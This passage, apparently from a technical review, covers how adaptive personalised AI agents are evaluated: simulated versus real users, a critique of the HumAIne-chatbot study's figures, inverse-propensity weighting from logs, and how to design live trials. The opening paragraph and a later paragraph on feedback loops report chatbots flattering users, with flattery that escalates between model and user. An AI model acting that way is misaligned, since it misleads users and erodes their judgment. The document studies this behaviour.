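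Showing users their profile helps less when they enjoy the distortion. Some of the participants Cheng and colleagues studied described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair, and telling people that advice came from an AI did not reduce its influence on them. A user who believes they are usually right may see nothing to correct in a profile that has adapted to this belief. Resetting the profile removes what the agent has learned, but the user keeps any habits and beliefs they picked up from the agent, and their next reactions will start to teach it the same things again.

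## Testing adaptation with simulated and real users

An agent can get better ratings by flattering its user, so rising satisfaction alone doesn't show that adaptation helps. A fair test has users talk to both an agent that adapts and one that doesn't, and in most studies language models simulate those users.

### A close look at HumAIne-chatbot

*HumAIne-Chatbot* (Makridis, Fragiadakis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chatbot that builds a profile of each user from typing speed, sentiment, time spent and likes. The profile changes the language model's prompt to set how complex, detailed, technical and formal the answer should be. The chatbot uses typing speed and grammar as rough signs of expertise. Typing speed is easier to defend as a sign of expertise than as a sign of satisfaction, though the evidence for the link to expertise is thin.

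In the first stage, a language model chats with the agent while playing invented characters with written life stories. The researchers know each character's traits, so they can use supervised learning to train a profiler that infers traits from how a character writes. The profiler gives the agent an initial estimate of a new user's traits. In the second stage, the profiler learns from live users through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method with one network that chooses actions and another that predicts the reward. PPO makes an action more likely if it did better than predicted, but limits the gain from changing its probability in a single update. With a typical limit of 20%, raising a probability of 0.30 beyond 0.36 brings no further gain.

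The reward for a conversation is

$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,\qquad r_t=f(\text{turn length}_t,\ \text{feedback}_t),$$

where feedback covers sentiment and ratings. Makridis and colleagues never define $f$. A reader can't tell how much a longer turn should count, or how many likes would make up for an angry message. Their description also mentions return visits, which the formula leaves out. The experiments with BlenderBot and the shopping-mall robot showed how strongly such choices affect behaviour, so two teams could follow this description and build very different chatbots.

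A language model simulated 50 personas who talked to the personalised chatbot and to a version without the adaptive profile. Mean satisfaction was 45% higher with personalisation (0.173 versus 0.119, p < 0.001).

Several of the published figures are inconsistent. The researchers say they measured satisfaction from 1 to 5, yet no session scored above 0.318. If they rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1, the two means would correspond to about 1.7 and 1.5 out of 5, and users would have been dissatisfied with both chatbots. They report 150 sessions, three per persona, but a histogram caption gives 50. The t-value and confidence intervals match 50 sessions for each version, or 100 in total. The "overall" mean of 0.173 is the personalised version's mean, whereas the average of both versions would be 0.146. Sessions averaged 23 messages in 4.13 minutes, or 5.6 messages a minute, so the published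 rate of 334.55 a minute is probably a mislabelled hourly rate.

It is also unclear whether the reinforcement learning stage ran. In the abstract, the researchers describe an online learner that refines each user's model, but in the methods section they write that they "will transition" to reinforcement learning as the system matures. They report that profiles became more accurate over two or three sessions, but they give no figures and did not test a version with profiles but without online learning. If PPO did run, three sessions would have supplied only about 35 user messages per persona, very little for training neural networks. Session length varied by only about ten seconds around its mean, so it contained almost no information about engagement. Because language models don't type, any typing speed must have come from the simulation software.

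In this simulation, answers adapted to a persona's profile scored higher than generic ones on a measure the researchers didn't fully specify. If each version had 50 sessions, their rank test implies that a random personalised session outscored a random generic one 72% of the time, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiment doesn't show that online learning caused the difference, that typing speed or sentiment helped, or that real users would notice an improvement. Makridis and colleagues acknowledge that personas can't capture the complexity of human behaviour, and they plan trials in real settings.

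### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users are more patient than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of the customer in tau-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark used to test FABLE. On the same 165 tasks, the same agent had a success rate of 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

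The simulators made the agent's job easier. A typical simulated customer gave a name, email address, order number and date in the first message, while a typical person asked for help with a return and gave a first name. People also complained when things went wrong, whereas simulators more often suggested another approach. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's.

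Feedback also differed. When GPT-5.1 and the human participants rated how human the agent seemed in the same conversations, GPT-5.1's average score was higher by 55% of the scale's range. The benchmark's automatic score counted some conversations as failures, but people considered 70.6% of these successful. Some of these people may have been wrong, since a customer can't always see whether the agent changed the order correctly. The disagreement still matters for the FABLE experiment, because a similar automatic score made up most of its feedback.

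Newer models have not closed the gap. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real ChatGPT users. A language model described each user's behavior, such as how they made requests and gave feedback, and software sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. The researchers then measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across the groups, with 0 meaning no difference. On coding tasks, two sets of real users differed by 0.028, while the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. On writing tasks, the corresponding figures were 0.020 and 0.466.

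When Gemini simulated programmers, it rarely produced the terse commands that real ones send, and it added greetings, enthusiasm and thanks. The added thanks could mislead any agent that treats thanks as approval, as VARS does. Mehri and colleagues reduced the gap between simulated and real users slightly by mixing conversations from two simulators.

For personalisation, the main question is whether a simulator can reproduce one person's choices. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X* with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated language models two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was a standard model, another had a description of the person in its prompt, a third was trained on everyone's pooled ratings, and the fourth was trained on the same ratings but learned a separate representation of each person. GPT-4o then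 repeated the experiment in the role of each participant, using the values and preferences that person had written down.

Averaged over everyone, the simulated users ranked the models almost exactly as people did. But GPT-4o picked a given person's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It reached 40% when it read that person's actual conversations. People are not perfectly consistent themselves, since the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 69% of the time, but GPT-4o was still far below that level. It also had a strong position bias, ranking the model listed first as the best in 45% of trials and the one listed last in only 7%.

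Simulation can therefore help a designer reject a model that nearly everyone dislikes, but it is much less reliable for testing whether an agent has learned one person's taste. In the CODuel study, Puech and colleagues compared the choices of simulated students with those of two researchers who had read the same written profiles. This was an easier check, and it didn't test whether a simulator can predict a real student's choices.

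Simulators also represent some groups worse than others. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), participants in the United States completed retail tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Across difficulty levels, simulated success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A designer who tested only in simulation would have missed much of the second group's difficulty.

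In the same study, simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks (0% simulated, 31% with people) and overestimated it on moderate ones (60% and 39%). Part of this pattern may be a statistical artefact, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by their success in five simulated runs, and five failures in a row often reflect bad luck as well as difficulty.

### How simulation can inflate or hide a gain

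An agent learns faster from simulated users if their feedback contains fewer errors than real users' feedback. Suppose a simulated student's reactions are wrong 5% of the time and a real student's are wrong 25% of the time. By the earlier formula for random errors, the real student has to give about 3.2 times as much feedback, so progress that takes 20 questions in simulation would take about 65. Simulated users also don't leave when the agent tries something that fails. All the HumAIne sessions ran to completion, whereas 15% of the people who received random lessons from MathBot dropped out.

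Simulation can also hide the benefit of learning about individual users. When GPT-4o played Kirk and colleagues' participants, it often repeated details from its profile word for word. Even an agent that doesn't learn can adapt to users who state their preferences, so learning adds little. Simulated users also resemble one another more than people do, which favours a model pooled across users. When GPT-4o judged real people's conversations, it ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, although people slightly preferred the personalised one.

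Some feedback loops disappear in simulation. With real people, flattery from the model predicted more flattery from the user in the next message, and flattery from the user predicted more from the model. With simulated users, flattery from the user instead predicted less from the model. A designer testing for runaway sycophancy could wrongly conclude from such a simulation that the agent corrects itself.

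In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) trained a bandit to choose among 20 teaching prompts according to the subject and topic, but its advantage with simulated students disappeared with real ones. A language model scored each conversation on 14 criteria, such as whether the student showed understanding. With simulated students, the bandit scored 0.694 and the tutoring company's usual prompt scored 0.647. In a later test of 656 conversations with 359 Dutch high-school students, the bandit scored 0.565 and the usual prompt 0.569.

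The live bandit had much less training in simulation than the benchmark bandit and kept learning from real students, so the two results don't isolate the effect of simulation. They still show that a clear lead with simulated students doesn't guarantee a lead with real ones. The live bandit was also a shared model that adapted to school subjects, not to individual students.

### Estimating a policy's value from logs

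Once an agent has served real users, a designer can use its logs to estimate how a different policy would have performed. This is hard because each turn reveals the reward only for the action the agent chose, and the agent chose some actions more often than others. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for those uneven choices.

Let $p(a\mid x)$ be the propensity, the probability with which the agent chose action $a$ in situation $x$. Let $\pi$ be the new policy and $\mu(x,a)$ the expected reward. If the designer multiplies each logged reward by $\pi(a\mid x)/p(a\mid x)$, its expected value in situation $x$ becomes

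$$\sum_a p(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{p(a\mid x)}\,\mu(x,a)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(x,a).$$

The propensities cancel, leaving the average reward that the new policy would have earned. The estimate from $n$ logged turns is therefore

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{p_t}\,r_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the propensity recorded at turn $t$. The agent must have given some chance to every action the new policy might take, because a log contains no evidence about an action that had no chance of being used.

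Suppose the tutor answered 100 questions and used the step-by-step format with probability 0.2 each time. It gave 20 step-by-step answers, and the student liked 14 of them. To evaluate a policy that always answers step by step, the designer gives each of those 20 answers a weight of $1/0.2=5$ and each short answer a weight of 0. The estimate is

$$\frac{14\times5}{100}=0.7.$$

Dividing 14 by 20 gives the same answer here, because the propensity never changed. When it does change, the simple average can be wrong. Suppose the tutor used steps with probability 0.8 for 50 computation questions and 0.2 for 50 definitions, and the student liked 32 of 40 step-by-step computations and 4 of 10 step-by-step definitions. The simple average is 36 out of 50, or 0.72. Weighting gives

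$$\frac{32/0.8+4/0.2}{100}=0.60,$$

which is the average of 80% for computations and 40% for definitions. The simple average is too high because the tutor mostly used steps where the student liked them.

The correction becomes unreliable when propensities are small. If the student likes a fraction $m$ of step-by-step answers and the propensity is always $p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m/p-m^2}{n}}.$$

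The table uses $m=0.7$ and $n=100$.

| Propensity | Expected number of step-by-step answers | Amount each like adds to the estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

With a propensity of 0.05, six likes would give an estimated like rate of 1.2, which is impossible. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ prevents this. In the original example, it also reduces the standard error from about 0.17 to 0.10, but it adds a small bias. It doesn't make up for the lack of data on a format the student rarely saw.

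Very small propensities are common in practice. Chang and colleagues' bandit used its top-rated prompt 80% of the time and otherwise drew a prompt at random according to its estimated probabilities. A lower-rated prompt with an estimated probability of 0.05 therefore had a true propensity of $0.2\times0.05=0.01$. If the log recorded 0.05 instead, the estimate for that prompt would be one-fifth of the correct value.

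The problem is worse when evaluating whole conversations, because the weights multiply across turns. If the tutor used steps with probability 0.2 on each of five turns, only one conversation in 3,125 would use steps every time, and its weight would be 3,125. Logs are therefore much better for comparing single answers than for testing a policy that changes how a conversation develops.

Even correct propensities don't make up for missing likes, because they correct for the tutor's choices but not for the student's decision to vote. Suppose the student was satisfied with 14 of the 20 step-by-step answers but pressed like on only seven. The estimate falls from 0.7 to 0.35, which could rank step-by-step answers below short ones even if the student prefers the step-by-step answers.

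A designer could correct for that too by dividing by the probability of a vote, but nobody records that probability, and it may depend on how satisfied the student was. Chang and colleagues had a similar problem because many students skipped the exercises that would have measured learning. They used the language model's score instead, which averaged 0.599 when students went on to the exercises and 0.560 when they didn't. This weak association doesn't show that the score measures learning.

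### Trials with real people

Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate a personalised model that had learned from them, a pooled model and a generic model. Compared with the generic model, the personalised model scored 5.78 points higher on a 100-point scale and the pooled model 4.33 points higher. The direct difference between the personalised and pooled models was 1.46 points, so about three quarters of the improvement required no knowledge of the individual.

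The model with a description of the person in its prompt scored 3.61 points below the standard one, partly because its answers were shorter. It was a small open model with a simple prompt, so this is weak evidence against describing users to current frontier models. All training took place before the test, so no model learned from participants during it.

The experiment also suggests that implicit signals are weak evidence of what users prefer. The model that participants spoke to first, or wrote the most to, matched the one they said they preferred in only about 30% to 39% of cases, compared with 25% by chance.

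The strongest live evidence for adapting to individuals comes from a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave all the students the same chatbot and randomly assigned them to a fixed or an adaptive sequence of practice problems. For each student in the adaptive group, the software estimated starting performance, learning speed and the highest level the student could reach, partly from the number of serious attempts at a problem and the quality of the student's conversation with the chatbot. It then simulated many possible sequences of difficulty levels, chose the next problem from the best one, and repeated this after each problem.

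On a final exam without AI help, the adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. The exam was a good outcome measure because students couldn't raise their scores just by enjoying the chatbot. The analysis covered 770 of the 1,047 participants and excluded those who had dropped out or cheated, among others, so it provides little evidence about students who leave the course. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

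The trial tested problem difficulty, not reply style. It also had no pooled comparison group, so a single better sequence for everyone might have achieved some of the same gain. In the MathBot data, the best policy for each question gave all learners the same option.

Studies of personalised replies have mostly used memory or profiles rather than learning from rewards. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations with one group, used survey answers from another and had no personal information about the third. Participants found it more competent and useful each day and felt closer to it, at about the same rate in all three groups. Without the third group, the researchers could easily have mistaken an effect of repeated use for an effect of personalisation.

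*MindfulAgents* (2026) describes a longer trial that included four weeks of live use and compared personalised and static meditation agents. The personalised agent did not learn from feedback, though the researchers suggest it could in a longer deployment. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to a language-model agent that learned how to answer each person from that person's own rewards.

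### A convincing live test

For the maths tutor, such a trial would need at least three groups. One would use an adaptive tutor that learns each student's preferred format, another a pooled tutor that learns one policy from everybody in its group, and the third a fixed tutor that does not learn. Comparing the adaptive tutor with the fixed one shows whether learning helps, and comparing it with the pooled one shows whether learning about individuals adds anything. The fixed tutor should let students choose a format in the settings, because adaptation is only worthwhile if it works better than letting students choose for themselves.

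Each student should stay in one group throughout, because a student who switches brings habits from the previous tutor. Each group's data should also stay separate. Otherwise, the pooled tutor would learn from students the adaptive tutor had already influenced.

The adaptive and control agents should be identical except for the learning, and that includes their prompts. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, people in the memory group were less willing than those in the non-personalised group to follow the chatbot's advice after the first session, when it had nothing to remember yet. The researchers suspect that extra instructions about personalisation in the chatbot's prompt caused the difference. Without matched prompts, researchers could mistake such an effect for a result of learning.

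If the tutor learns from likes and repeated questions, the main outcome has to be a different measure, such as an unaided test some weeks later. Researchers should also measure what students do, because self-reports can miss changes. In the same study, software counts showed that personal disclosures rose faster with the chatbot that used memory, but participants' own reports showed no difference between groups.

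The trial needs to run for weeks to cover the cold start, the fading of novelty and any shift in students' tastes. Keeping people that long is hard. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents through Persistent Memory* (2025) reports high early dropout from a pilot that asked for only ten minutes a day over five days. Researchers should therefore try to test students who stop using the tutor as well as those who continue, and analyse everyone in the group they were first assigned to.

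The trial also has to be large. A simple comparison needs about 700 students per group, or 2,100 for all three, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. The difference between adaptive and pooled tutors may well be smaller, and detecting a difference half that size takes four times as many students. Adjusting for pre-course test scores would reduce these numbers.

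The average score can rise even when some students are seriously harmed. If 90 students gain two points and ten lose eight, the average rises by one point. Researchers can't observe each student's gain, because each student uses only one of the two tutors, but they can compare the lowest tenth of scores in each group. They should also report results for groups chosen before the trial, such as students with low starting scores or those who speak a different dialect or language at home. If they instead pick out the worst results afterwards, they will partly be selecting students who had a bad day.
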